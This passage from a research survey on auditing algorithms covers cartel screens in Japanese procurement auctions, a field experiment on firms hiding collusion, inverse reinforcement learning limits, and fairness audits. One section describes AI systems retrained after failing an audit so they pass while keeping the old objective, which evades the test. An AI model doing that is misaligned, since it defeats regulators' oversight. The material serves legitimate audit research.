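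Eschenbaum and Meylahn present the method as a way to choose which policies to investigate further. They offer no threshold for suspicion. A path that runs through one point may reflect an operational limit or an arbitrary response to prices that rarely occurred in training. The method also misses firms that would punish a deviation by competing forever, because no other point in the graph then leads to the high price. Of the 28 equilibria they classified as competitive, 27 contained a hidden arrangement of this kind, although the learning algorithms seldom produced one.

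The seller that charges 49 or 100 cents at random has very high regret, but a search for punishment would not reveal it because it never punishes anyone. The method does not yet cover random policies, or policies that keep learning after the regulator has copied them. The number of queries also grows quickly. Three firms with fifteen prices each and a memory of two rounds have more than 11 million combinations of past prices, and a regulator who checks only a sample may miss the ones that lead to punishment. The regulator also has to verify that the copy it received is the policy the firm uses.

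## Tests that competitive firms always pass, and how firms respond to being tested

An auditor without a seller's price logs or software may still have a public record of bids. Governments often buy construction work through sealed-bid auctions, in which the lowest bidder wins and is paid its bid, and many publish all the bids afterwards. Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, used such records from Japan to calculate how much of the bidding could be competitive. They call a bid competitive if it maximises the firm's expected profit in that auction, given what the firm knows and how its rivals bid. A cartel member that bids high to let another member win has a different objective. The firms in this study were run by people, not software.

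### Winning bids with no close rivals

The data cover 7,111 municipal auctions held between 2004 and 2018 and 78,272 national auctions held between 2001 and 2006. For each bid, Chassang and colleagues calculated how far it was above or below the lowest rival bid, as a share of the reserve price, which is the most the government will pay. Half of the losing bids in the municipal auctions were within 2% of winning. Yet surprisingly few were only just above the winning bid, and the same was true of the national auctions.

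Such a gap makes a higher bid profitable. Suppose a firm bids 100 and wins 20% of the time, and no rival ever bids between 100 and 101. If the firm had bid 101, it would have won the same contracts and earned 1 more on each. For 100 to be the better bid, the chance of winning, D, must fall enough to outweigh the higher price. If c is the cost of doing the work, this means:

(100 − c) × D(100) ≥ (101 − c) × D(101)

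The cost cannot be negative, and a higher bid cannot raise the chance of winning, so the condition implies that 100 × D(100) is at least 101 × D(101). A firm that wins 20% of the time at 100 must therefore win at most 19.8% of the time at 101. In general, raising a competitive bid by 1% must reduce the chance of winning by about 1% or more. The auditor can check this without knowing the firm's costs.

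The auditor cannot see what the firm believes about its chances of winning. But the firm learns all the bids after each auction, so its errors in judging those chances should average out over many auctions, as in the method of Pakes and colleagues. Its average beliefs should then match how often each bid would have won. This holds whatever the firms know about one another, even if their costs and information change between auctions. As with instruments, the auditor may select auctions only by what the firm knew when it bid, such as the city or the size of its own bid, and not by whether it won.

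### Comparing each bid with a higher and a lower one

Chassang and colleagues illustrate the method with auctions in the city of Tsuchiura between 2007 and 2009. If a firm there had bid 2% less, its average chance of winning would have risen from 22.6% to 66.2%. For a firm with these chances that bids 100, the lower bid is unprofitable only if:

0.226 × (100 − c) ≥ 0.662 × (98 − c)

This requires a cost of at least 97. Competition can therefore explain why such a firm didn't bid less, but only if its profit margin was very thin.

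A thin margin makes a slightly higher bid more attractive. At a cost of 97, raising the bid from 100 to 100.08 increases the profit on each contract from 3 to 3.08, which is worthwhile unless the chance of winning falls by at least 2.6%. At a cost of 67, a fall of 0.24% would be enough to deter the firm. In Tsuchiura, bids 0.08% higher would have won almost as often. So although high costs could explain why firms did not bid less, they make it harder to explain why firms did not bid slightly more.

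Some bids may be competitive even if others are not. To find the largest possible competitive share, Chassang and colleagues let costs and beliefs differ from bid to bid. They then use a linear program to find the costs and beliefs that make as many bids as possible competitive, while keeping average beliefs consistent with the observed chances of winning. They allow for sampling error, so the result is at least as large as the true share with 95% confidence. They also limit how far a bid can exceed the firm's cost, to between 2.5% and 50%.

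| Alternative bids considered | Largest competitive share in Tsuchiura |
|---|---|
| 0.08% higher | 87% |
| 0.08% higher, or just low enough to break a tie | 86% |
| 2% lower | 100% |
| All three | 40% |

With all three comparisons, at least 60% of the bids were not competitive. This figure depends on the minimum markup of 2.5%, and a regulator who allowed for thinner margins would get a weaker result. The 87% in the first row does not depend on the markup. But comparison with a higher bid can expose only bids that had some chance of winning, because a firm that was certain to lose had nothing to gain by bidding more.

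Tsuchiura is not a typical city, and Chassang and colleagues chose it partly because earlier work had found evidence of collusion there. In the full datasets, comparison with higher bids alone detected very little, perhaps because the data mix competitive and non-competitive firms. In each dataset, they also tested the 30 most active firms one by one. The largest share of a firm's bids that could be competitive was below 100% for 18 of the municipal firms and 24 of the national ones. The lowest figures were 86% for a municipal firm and 71% for a national one, so at least 29% of that national firm's bids were not competitive.

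These bounds are valid but not sharp. Sharp bounds would require beliefs to match the observed chances separately for each firm, bid and cost. Chassang and colleagues judged that this would demand too much of the data and assume too much sophistication in the bidders.

### Before and after cartel investigations

Japan's competition authority investigated four groups of firms in the national data: installers of electric traffic signs, bridge builders, floodgate builders and suppliers of prestressed concrete. Chassang and colleagues left out the bridge builders because that group had only 58 bids after the investigation. For the other three groups, the largest share of bids that competition could explain was higher after the investigation than before, as one would expect if collusion had declined.

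The results for the period after the investigations are less clear on their own. At a 90% confidence level instead of 95%, some of the later bids by floodgate builders and concrete suppliers still appeared non-competitive. When the researchers considered a bid 0.2% higher instead of 0.1%, only the concrete suppliers' bids did. They suspected that the floodgate result came from too few bids. The concrete suppliers had at first denied the charges and seem to have kept colluding for some time, which is consistent with the test. But a rise in an upper bound does not prove that firms began to compete, since a smaller sample also loosens the bound.

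Other comparisons give mixed support. In the municipal auctions, competition could explain a smaller share of bids above 90% of the reserve price than of lower bids, as one would expect if cartels raise prices. But the results for individual firms were almost uncorrelated with those of a screen that had helped Swiss authorities open an investigation that led to sanctions against eight firms. Chassang and colleagues suggest this is because the Swiss screen measures only the gap above the winning bid and does not consider what firms could gain by bidding less.

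### What a failed test leaves open

A firm can fail the test without colluding if it bids optimally given its beliefs about how its rivals bid, but those beliefs are wrong. The test also cannot distinguish an explicit agreement from tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an agreement.

Random mistakes are a less convincing explanation, because they would tend to fill the gap above the winning bid and because the firms had many chances to learn that other bids would have earned more.

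The method also assumes that winning a contract does not change a firm's later costs. But a firm with limited capacity may be reluctant to win, and one that gains experience from each job may be eager to. Chassang and colleagues argue that neither effect is likely to explain the data. Limited capacity acts like a higher cost, which makes it even stranger that firms did not bid more, while learning from experience acts like a lower cost, which makes it stranger that they did not bid less. This argument is persuasive for each effect separately, but they describe it as a rapid analysis and did not estimate either effect.

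Passing the test proves little, because any bid passes if some combination of costs and beliefs could justify it. The researchers accept this limitation because an investigation is costly for an innocent firm.

### How a screen can strengthen a cartel

A less cautious test can waste an investigation or, worse, help a cartel discipline its own members, as *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) shows. The paper's example is a screen that fails every firm in the market if the winning bid changes abruptly, since this may mean that a cartel has formed or collapsed.

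Suppose two firms with no costs compete for a series of contracts, each worth up to 100, and value income from each contract at 40% of income from the one before. If both always bid 100, each wins half the time, and its expected income is worth 50 + 20 + 8 and so on, or about 83. If one firm bids slightly less, it earns almost 100, but its rival then bids zero in every later auction, so neither earns anything more. Undercutting is still worth more than cooperating, so the cartel cannot last.

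With the screen in place, undercutting also leads to a penalty. Once the rival bids zero, the winning bid falls to zero whatever the firm that undercut does, and both firms fail the screen. That firm gained at most 50 by undercutting, so a penalty with a present value above 50 is enough to deter it. Both firms can then keep bidding 100 up to the final auction before the test, so the regulator's screen makes possible a cartel that would otherwise have failed.

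### Why safe tests avoid this

Ortner and colleagues propose that regulators use safe tests. A competitive firm passes a safe test with a probability that approaches one as the number of observed auctions grows, whatever its costs and information, and even if all its rivals are colluding. The test must judge each firm separately.

A cartel cannot use such a test as a threat, because any member can leave, make the most profitable bid in each auction and expect to pass. The others can still start a price war, as they could without the regulator, but they cannot make the firm that left fail the test. If a competitive firm has a 0.01% chance of failing by accident and the penalty is 10 million yen, the test costs it 1,000 yen on average. The harm to an industry in which every firm competes is limited for the same reason.

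Ortner and colleagues proved that as the data accumulate and accidental failures become rare enough, the regulator's test creates no collusive arrangements that the firms could not have sustained without it. The result needs several assumptions:

- The true costs and information are among those the regulator considers possible.
- Winning one auction does not change a firm's costs in later ones.
- Firms understand how their rivals bid and can work out their own best response.
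- Accidental failures become rare fast enough to offset any increase in the penalty as monitoring continues.

The test for a gap above the winning bid is safe as long as costs are not negative. The 40% figure for Tsuchiura needs a stronger restriction on costs, because a competitive firm with a markup below 2.5% might fail a test based on it. A regulator who narrows the range of possible costs makes a test more powerful but may make it unsafe.

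Safe tests can also make collusion harder. Suppose every firm spends at least 2% of the reserve price on preparing a bid. A competitive firm must expect to recover this, so it needs a reasonable profit on each contract it wins. If a rival often bid just below it, the firm could win many more contracts by bidding slightly less. Ortner and colleagues' result implies that a competitive firm ties with the lowest rival bid, or loses to it by 0.1% of the reserve price or less, at most 5% of the time. A test that fails firms exceeding this limit is therefore safe. In their two-firm example, the most profitable form of collusion fails this test, and if the firms are only moderately patient, no profitable collusion remains.

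Several familiar screens are not safe. Some look for firms that win less often when they already have a lot of work, because cartels often take turns winning. But a cartel can arrange its bids so that an honest outsider, responding as best it can, shows the same pattern. A regulator can still use such a screen if it investigates only firms that also fail a safe test. An unsafe test does not necessarily help cartels, because rivals cannot use it to punish a firm that can always find some way to pass without losing money.

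Once a regulator announces a safe test, firms should rarely fail it, because any cartel that survives will have adapted to pass. Such adaptation may also explain the gap above the winning bid. Regulators have long looked for bids that are suspiciously close together, and Ortner and colleagues suggest that cartels opened the gap to avoid detection. If so, cartels that were adapting to a test for close bids created the gap that a different test treats as evidence of collusion.

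### An experiment with 240 suspected firms

*A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance* (Kawai and Nakabayashi, 2024) studies how firms respond when shown evidence that they may be rigging bids. It uses Japanese national auctions in which the firm with the highest ratio of quality to price wins. When two competitive firms almost tie on this score, each is about equally likely to win, so narrow winners and narrow losers should bid the same price on average. In a second test, competitive firms that almost tie for the lowest price should have the same score on average.

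Kawai and Nakabayashi tested just over 4,000 firms using auctions from April 2015 to March 2017. At the 5% level, 1,143 firms failed at least one test. They then inspected a graph of each firm's bids and kept the 240 with clear evidence of non-competitive bidding. They estimate that fewer than 2% of these 240 firms were competitive, assuming their judgement of the graphs was at least as reliable as a purely statistical cut-off.

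Many of the 240 firms bid in the same auctions, so the researchers sorted them into 26 groups that rarely bid against each other and matched the groups in 13 pairs. They chose one group from each pair at random, subject to keeping the chosen and unchosen groups similar. In February 2019 they sent letters to the 107 firms in the chosen groups and none to the other 133. Each letter explained the tests and compared the firm's results with those of Nippo, a paving company that the competition authority had prosecuted for bid-rigging.

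| Measure | Firms sent letters, before | Firms sent letters, after | Other firms, before | Other firms, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow losers' price above the winner's | 2.0% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Score below that of a lowest bidder with almost the same price | 3.0% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 1.5% |

After the letters, both measures were close to what competition predicts for the firms that received them. To check whether this could be chance, Kawai and Nakabayashi repeated the comparison for all 704 ways they could have assigned the letters. The relative improvement was more extreme than in 95.2% of these assignments on the first measure, but only 72.3% on the second. The second result is not statistically significant. When the two measures are combined, 6.4% of the assignments gave a more extreme result, so the evidence that the letters changed the firms' bidding is suggestive but not overwhelming.

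Kawai and Nakabayashi conclude that the firms continued to collude and concealed the evidence. Prices usually fall sharply when a cartel ends, but winning bids stayed at about 95% of the reserve price in both groups. An earlier draft, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023), included another check. If two competitive firms almost tie, the one that has won less work recently should be no more likely to win. After the letters, narrow winners among the firms that received them still tended to have won less work recently than narrow losers. The draft shows this pattern only in graphs.

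The letters came from researchers who could not fine anyone, and nobody published the accusations. In two earlier cases, suspicious conduct by share dealers on NASDAQ and by banks that reported the LIBOR interest rate stopped soon after newspapers wrote about it. The experiment therefore shows how firms may respond to a private warning, but they might respond differently to a regulator.

A regulator can also change the auction itself. In *Scoring and Cartel Discipline in Procurement Auctions*, Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2025) found that winning bids fell significantly when the same ministry began to include subjective judgements of quality in its scoring, and that competition could not explain the fall. Their model suggests that subjective scores made it harder for cartels to monitor their members.

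### AI systems retrained after an audit

None of these studies tested an AI system, so applying their results to one is an inference. A developer whose system fails an audit can retrain it until it passes, much as the firms in Japan changed their bids after receiving the letters. The new system may pass because it has a different objective, or because it pursues the old one without producing the pattern that the test measures. Data from before the developer knew about the test are therefore more informative about the original system than a later pass is about the new one. The auditor also cannot combine the earlier and later data, as with a platform that changes its ranking weights.

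The experiment suggests looking at results that the developer had no reason to target. Winning prices were better evidence of whether the cartels had ended than the original tests were. After a developer retrains a pricing algorithm, the comparable evidence would be whether customers pay less than in similar markets where nobody retrained the software. If several developers fail the same audit, a regulator could inform a random half of them first and compare the outcomes. It could also keep a second test secret, though developers might eventually work out what it measures.

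Another advantage of safe tests for AI systems would be that a developer whose software already competes would have no reason to retrain it. But software that is still learning may not yet have found its best response, so it may fail even if nobody designed it to collude. A regret audit has a similar problem with sellers that have never tried some prices. The proof that safe tests do not help cartels also assumes that firms anticipate the penalty and choose their strategies accordingly, but algorithms trained by separate companies without regard to the audit may not do so.

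Safe tests are harder to define outside markets. A procurement regulator can define innocent conduct as bidding to maximize expected profit in each auction. For a system that ranks posts or answers questions, someone would first have to specify the acceptable objectives, then show that a system with any of those objectives would pass the test.

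## Predicting what the system will do in new conditions

A regulator considering a new rule may care less about a system's objective than about what the system will do once the rule applies. Economists often estimate objectives to make this kind of prediction. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of Denmark, where taxes on new cars had been so high for so long that past data could not show what a lower tax would do. The researchers estimated people's preferences from their choices under the high tax, then simulated other taxes. They predicted that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel would benefit most Danes and increase revenue.

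Inverse reinforcement learning is the machine-learning counterpart of this work. In its largest published application known to Rawat and Rust, researchers used 110 million trips to estimate what Google Maps users want from a route. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Prediction is harder when a new rule changes how the world responds to a system's actions, because objectives that explain the past equally well may then imply different behaviour.

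### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning usually models a system as moving between states. In state s the system takes an action a, earns a reward r(s,a) and moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend on s and a. It maximises its total reward, with each step counting β times as much as the one before, where the discount factor β is between 0 and 1. The analyst observes the states and actions, estimates the probabilities of moving between states, and looks for rewards that explain the choices.

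If a reward r explains them, so does every reward of this form:

r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + β·E[h(s′)] − h(s)

Here h(s) is any number the analyst chooses for state s, and E[h(s′)] is the average of that number over the states the action may lead to. The added terms work like a bonus for entering a state and a matching penalty for leaving it, which cancel when the system plans ahead. The factor β is needed because the penalty comes one step later.

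Suppose a feed shows a user either calm or provocative posts in each session. Calm posts leave the user rested for the next session, and provocative posts leave them tired. The discount factor is 0.5. The table shows two possible rewards for the feed, A and B. B is A with h set to 0 for a rested user and 4 for a tired one. The totals include all later sessions, assuming the feed chooses as well as it can in them.

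| User and posts | Reward A | Total under A | Reward B | Total under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, calm | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Rested, provocative | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Tired, calm | 2 | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| Tired, provocative | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0 |

Calm posts are better by 2 in both states and under both rewards, so the feed always shows them. Under A, calm posts bring a higher immediate reward. Under B, provocative posts do, but they leave the user tired, which reduces the next session's reward by more than the feed gained. No record of the feed's choices under these conditions can show which explanation is right.

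*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves that no other rewards fit if the system makes mistakes according to a known exponential formula, like the one Liao and colleagues used for games. This leaves the auditor with one free number per state. The auditor learns even less from a system that always takes the best action. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any reward can fit if the auditor does not know how the system turns rewards into actions.

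### How a new rule separates them

Suppose a regulator requires a long break between sessions, so that every user starts rested. The feed's choice no longer affects the next session, so only the immediate reward matters. Under A, calm posts still earn the higher reward, 4 against 3. Under B, provocative posts now earn more, 5 against 4, because tiring the user no longer reduces later rewards. A rule meant to protect users would therefore lead feed B to show more provocative posts. This prediction applies once the feed has adapted to the rule. Software with a fixed policy would keep showing calm posts until its owner retrained it.

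The two rewards differ only in h for a tired user, which is 0 in A and 4 in B. Any other value would also explain the feed's past choices. Under the new rule, the feed shows calm posts if the value is below 2 and provocative posts if it is above 2. An auditor who can justify an upper limit below 2, perhaps from data on how much advertisers pay to reach tired users, can predict that the feed will show calm posts without knowing its exact reward.

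Some predictions hold for the whole family. Behaviour will stay the same if conditions do, and the effect of a fine or subsidy can be predicted if it leaves users' responses unchanged. A fine takes the same amount from A as from B, so the differences between them still cancel. For example, a one-off payment for showing provocative posts in a single session would have to exceed 2 to change the choice of either feed. But the regulator must be able to express the payment in the same units as the reward. Rawat and Rust cite recent work that identifies further predictions of this kind.

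Economists often select one member of the family by assuming they know the reward for one action in every state. If an analyst assumes that calm posts always earn zero, the only reward that fits gives provocative posts −2 in both states. The analyst would then predict calm posts under the new rule, which is right for A and wrong for B. Rawat and Rust warn that a model based on this assumption can fit past behaviour perfectly and still predict badly.

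The auditor also needs to know what the reward is for. Feed B earns an extra 2 when it shows provocative posts. If it earns this for the posts themselves, it keeps the 2 under the new rule. If it earns the 2 only when the user becomes tired, the break removes it, and the feed goes back to calm posts. Under the old conditions provocative posts always tired the user, so the auditor cannot tell from the data which of these the feed is rewarded for.

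Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a more extreme example of this problem. A robot that tries to move right on a slippery floor is equally likely to land straight to the right, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward might give 1 wherever the robot lands, while another might give 2 for either diagonal landing and −1 for landing straight to the right. Both average 1, so they explain the same behaviour. On a dry floor, where the robot always lands straight to the right, the first reward favours moving right and the second penalises it.

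### When the objective is known but the system's beliefs are not

These predictions assume that the system knows how its environment works. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies what an analyst can predict without knowing what the system expects in new conditions. In the paper's main results, the analyst observes the system's utility, a number between 0 and 1, so the objective is known. The analyst does not know the system's internal model of the world, which the system uses to work out the effects of its decisions. The paper treats this model as a mathematical description that matches the system's behaviour, and makes no claim about how the software works inside.

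A system is grounded in an environment if its model gives the correct probabilities for the results of every decision there. A system that learned by trial and error in an environment is plausibly grounded in it. But grounding doesn't determine what the system predicts after an intervention that sets some variable Z to a value z, because many models that give the same probabilities in the original environment can give different ones after the intervention.

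Bellot and colleagues define the preference gap between two decisions as the difference in their expected utility according to the system's own model. A system is weakly predictable in the new conditions if at least one decision is worse than some alternative under every model that fits the data. An analyst can then be sure the system will not take that decision, which may be enough if it is the dangerous one. The system is strongly predictable if the analyst can rule out every decision except one.

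Their first theorem gives an exact test. It uses three numbers from the original environment, all for the cases in which the system takes some decision d. The first, p, is the probability that Z equals z and that the system faces the situation of interest, c. The second, g, is the average utility in those cases. The third, m, is the probability that Z has some value other than z. The lowest expected utility that any fitting model can give to d in situation c after the intervention is:

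L(d) = g·p / (p + m)

The highest is:

H(d) = (g·p + m) / (p + m)

The system is weakly predictable if and only if L(d) − H(d*) > 0 for some pair of decisions d and d*. The analyst can then rule out d*, because its best case is worse than the worst case of d. As with the lender's refused applicants, the data show the results only where Z already equalled z, and the system's expectation for all other cases could be anything from 0 to 1.

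Bellot and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an invented medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1, and the AI's utility is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise.

| Patients in the original environment | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, good outcome | 20% | 40% |
| Level 1, poor outcome | 20% | 0% |
| Level 0, good outcome | 20% | 20% |
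| Level 0, poor outcome | 40% | 40% |

Treatment 1 works for 60% of these patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so a grounded AI chooses treatment 1. Suppose a hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to level 1. The AI has results for the 40% who were already at that level, but the data don't show what it expects for the other 60%. Its expected success rate across all patients could be anywhere from 20% to 80% for treatment 0, and from 40% to 100% for treatment 1.

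The preference gap in favour of treatment 1 could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the gap in favour of treatment 0 as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Neither lower bound is above zero, so the analyst cannot rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit the data exactly. In one, treatment 1 would work for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%.

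The test succeeds more easily when the new conditions resemble common cases in the old ones. Suppose instead that 90% of patients had already been at level 1, with good outcomes at that level for 60% of all patients on treatment 1 and 30% on treatment 0. The ranges would be 60% to 70% and 30% to 40%, so the analyst could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0.

### Weaker assumptions about the system

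The first theorem assumes that the system's beliefs about the original environment are exactly right, that it always maximises its expected utility and that this utility is the one the analyst measures. Bellot and colleagues relax each assumption. Under one form of slack, the system responds only to differences in utility larger than some amount λ, and the analyst can rule out a decision only when L(d) − H(d*) is greater than λ. The table shows how other changes affect the medical example.

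| Assumption | Lower bound on gap in favour of treatment 1 | Lower bound on gap in favour of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded AI, everyone set to level 1 | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The AI's probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI has its own measure of health, which is good in at least 90% of cases where the measured outcome is good | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| New population with 90% at level 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
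| Blood pressure changes in an unknown way | −1 | −1 |

The figures in the second row come from a random search, and the exact limits are slightly lower, at −0.6 and −0.9. The third row matters most to an auditor who does not know the system's objective. The bounds are still informative if the true objective is close to the measured one. But if the auditor knows nothing about how the two are related, both bounds fall to −1, the lowest possible value. Both bounds are also −1 in the last row, and Bellot and colleagues prove that this holds for any data. A regulator who knows that conditions will change, but not how, cannot use past behaviour to rule out any decision.

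More evidence narrows the range. If the system is grounded in several environments, the analyst can use the highest lower limit for one decision and the lowest upper limit for the other. Knowledge about causes can also narrow the range. In the medical example, the bounds tighten if some measured characteristic of the patients accounts for everything that affects both blood pressure and recovery.

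### The system's own view of fairness and harm

A regulator might also ask whether a system treats people differently when its own model predicts that its decisions will be unfair. Bellot and colleagues use a definition of fairness that compares a person's expected utility with what it would have been had the same person belonged to another group. A decision is fair according to the system's model if the model predicts no difference between the two.

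Behaviour provably reveals almost nothing about how the system expects group membership to affect people's utility. If people in one group have an average utility of 0.7, the system may expect that belonging to the other group would have changed it by anything from −0.7 to 0.3. This range always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so an auditor can never conclude from behaviour alone that the system expects its decisions to be unfair, or that it expects them to be close to fair. The result concerns only the system's beliefs, and an auditor can still measure whether two groups actually receive different treatment.

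According to the paper's introduction, the system's view of harm cannot be inferred from behaviour either, but the theorem on harm shows that behaviour does limit what that view can be. A decision harms someone if another decision would have left that person better off. In the original medical environment, treatment 1 fails for 40% of patients and treatment 0 would work for 40%. These could be the same people or entirely different ones, so a grounded AI may believe that choosing treatment 1 over treatment 0 harms anywhere from 0% to 40% of patients, but its behaviour rules out a belief in any higher figure.

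### Observations that narrow the set

The regulator of the feed could try the mandatory break on a small group of users before imposing it on everyone. If the feed adapts to the trial and always takes the best action, showing calm posts would mean that h for a tired user is at most 2, and showing provocative posts would mean that it is at least 2. If the feed instead makes mistakes according to a known exponential formula, the regulator could calculate the exact value of h from how often the feed shows provocative posts, and would then know the whole reward up to a constant.

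*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* gives a general version of this result. Two environments are enough to recover the reward up to a constant if, whenever a set of numbers h for one environment and a set for the other change the rewards identically, at least one of the sets gives every state the same number. The trial meets this condition. The system must also have the same objective in both environments, which is doubtful if the platform changes its ranking formula in between.

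The environments also need to differ enough in practice. Suppose the break works for only 2% of the users who see provocative posts. The difference between the incentives of feeds A and B is then 0.04 instead of 2, and an auditor would need roughly 2,500 times as many observations to tell the feeds apart with the same confidence.

A known end date can replace a second environment. In a user's last session before closing an account, there is no future reward to lose, so A shows calm posts and B shows provocative ones. The reward must stay the same until then, and the software must have information that the end is coming. Comparing two systems with the same reward but different discount factors can also reveal that reward, since one gives more weight to the future.

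The system's attitude to risk is another unknown. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) assume that the analyst knows the reward for each step but not how the system values gambles over the total reward. When the results of actions are certain, a cautious system behaves exactly like a reckless one. Even when results are uncertain, several attitudes to risk may fit the same behaviour but lead to different predictions in other environments. Lazzati and Metelli found that observing a system in several environments reduces this ambiguity too.

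### Small errors in the assumptions

Most of these methods require the analyst to know the discount factor and how actions change the environment. Skalse and Abate asked what happens if the analyst is slightly wrong about either. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the rewards rank all policies in the same order.

There is a proof that if the analyst assumes the wrong discount factor, however small the mistake, the distance between the inferred and the true reward cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. The same holds for mistakes about how actions change the environment. Even if all the analyst's assumptions are right, using an inferred reward in a new environment is risky, because two rewards that explain the old behaviour equally well can be at the maximum distance of 1 from each other, however slightly the new environment differs from the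 old one.

Another of their examples shows why. A system can go straight from a start to a finish, or stop at a halfway point along the way. Suppose the reward for reaching the halfway point rises by 0.99X and the reward for leaving it falls by X. With a discount factor of 0.99, the changes cancel and the system's choice is the same for any X. With a discount factor of 0.98, stopping halfway gains 0.01X. If X is 1,000, the gain is 10, which could easily outweigh everything else in the reward. An analyst who wrongly assumes a factor of 0.99 cannot rule out such a reward.

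These are worst cases, and they depend on very large hidden rewards that almost cancel. If an auditor can show that X is no more than 5, the leftover gain is at most 0.05. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments in which more accurate assumptions about behaviour reduced the error in the inferred reward. They prove that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can be equally damaging, but the proof relies on systems that are almost indifferent between all their options. They consider such systems unlikely.

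Some of the analyst's errors do no harm in the original environment. If the analyst uses the exponential formula but misjudges how often the system makes mistakes, the inferred reward has the wrong scale but still ranks all policies correctly. An analyst who assumes that the system always takes the best action has no such protection if the system departs from that assumption in any way.

Skalse and Abate say it is often difficult to work out afterwards which discount factor a system used. Developers normally choose this number before training, so a regulator could require them to disclose it without asking for the code or the weights.

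Even the assumed form of discounting may be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider someone who can pay 1 for a gym membership, then suffer 16 by exercising, then gain a benefit of 30. If the three steps have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person joins. Once they have joined, exercise has a weight of 1 and the benefit a weight of 1/2, so exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, and they go home.

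Skalse and Abate proved that the behaviour of agents whose preferences can reverse over time generally does not reveal enough about their reward to identify the best policy, even with unlimited data. They were mainly interested in people, who often reverse their preferences, but their definition also covers software that plans a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores everything after that.

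## Bounds in discrimination audits of algorithms

In some areas, an algorithm's unequal effects on different groups have legal consequences. US employment law prohibits selection methods with a disparate impact, meaning disproportionate harm to a protected group whatever the employer intended, unless the employer shows that the method is job-related and necessary for the business. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes the step that usually follows, in which even a necessary method is unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same interest. An auditor therefore has to find out both how large the disparity is and whether a better algorithm exists.

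### The frontier between accuracy and fairness

Suppose a lending algorithm makes the wrong decision for 20% of women and 12% of men, a gap of 8 points. An alternative that is wrong for 18% of women and 12% of men dominates it, because women get better decisions, men do no worse and the gap shrinks to 6 points. An alternative that is wrong for 22% of women and 17% of men does not dominate it, because both groups get worse decisions even though the gap shrinks to 5 points. *Algorithm Design* (2021), by Annie Liang and three co-authors, defines the fairness–accuracy frontier as the set of results that no feasible algorithm dominates.

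*Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) points out that many objectives agree with this ranking, including the lowest average error, the lowest error for the worse-off group and the most equal errors. An algorithm off the frontier is therefore not optimal for any objective that values only fairness and each group's accuracy. A company that uses one either values something else, such as low running costs, or chose badly, and outcomes alone do not show which.

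Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, make the link to objectives more exact by proving that, under some conditions on the data, every algorithm on the frontier minimises a non-negatively weighted sum of the two groups' errors and the size of the disparity. Their results also imply that any algorithm minimising such a sum is on the frontier, if accuracy has some weight. So an auditor who finds a less discriminatory alternative has shown that the identified set for those weights is empty.

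### A hospital that selected patients by cost

Auerbach and colleagues tested an algorithm that a large hospital used to enrol the 3% of patients with the highest risk scores in a special care programme. The data cover 43,202 White and 5,582 Black patients. The algorithm predicted each patient's health costs, but the researchers judged its accuracy by how many chronic illnesses the enrolled patients had in the following year, and its fairness by the gap in that number between Black and White patients.

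They searched for an alternative in half of the data and compared it with the hospital's algorithm in the other half. They did this with seven random splits and used the median result, because an auditor free to choose the split could pick one that gives the desired result by chance. With 14 independent tests at the 5% level, for example, the chance of at least one false finding is 51%.

| Average across the enrolled patients, range over seven splits | Hospital's algorithm | Alternative |
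|---|---|---|
| Chronic illnesses, Black patients | 6.32 to 6.88 | 7.44 to 7.86 |
| Chronic illnesses, White patients | 5.02 to 5.27 | 7.25 to 7.43 |
| Gap | 1.19 to 1.61 | 0.09 to 0.43 |

The hospital had been enrolling Black patients only when they were sicker than the White patients it enrolled. The alternative found sicker patients in both groups and nearly closed the gap between them. The median p-value was 0.0001, well below the test's threshold of 0.025, and the data support a 64% cut in the disparity with no loss of accuracy for either group.

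The hospital could still contest the objective. When Auerbach and colleagues defined accuracy as enrolling patients with high expected costs, the test no longer established that the algorithm could be improved. The algorithm may therefore have been a good way to find expensive patients, even though it was clearly not the best way to find sick ones. A court would have to decide whether finding expensive patients is a legitimate aim. The hospital could not use the cost result to prove that no alternative exists, because a better search might find one.

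### Outcomes that nobody observes

The hospital had records of later illness for all its patients. Lenders and courts see outcomes only for people who received a certain decision, a harder problem that researchers call selective labels. A lender sees repayment only from people who got a loan, and a court sees pretrial misconduct only from defendants it released. Every algorithm's error rate then depends partly on unknown outcomes, as the default rate did for the lender that approved 70% of applicants. The frontier also depends on them, so the data only bound its position.

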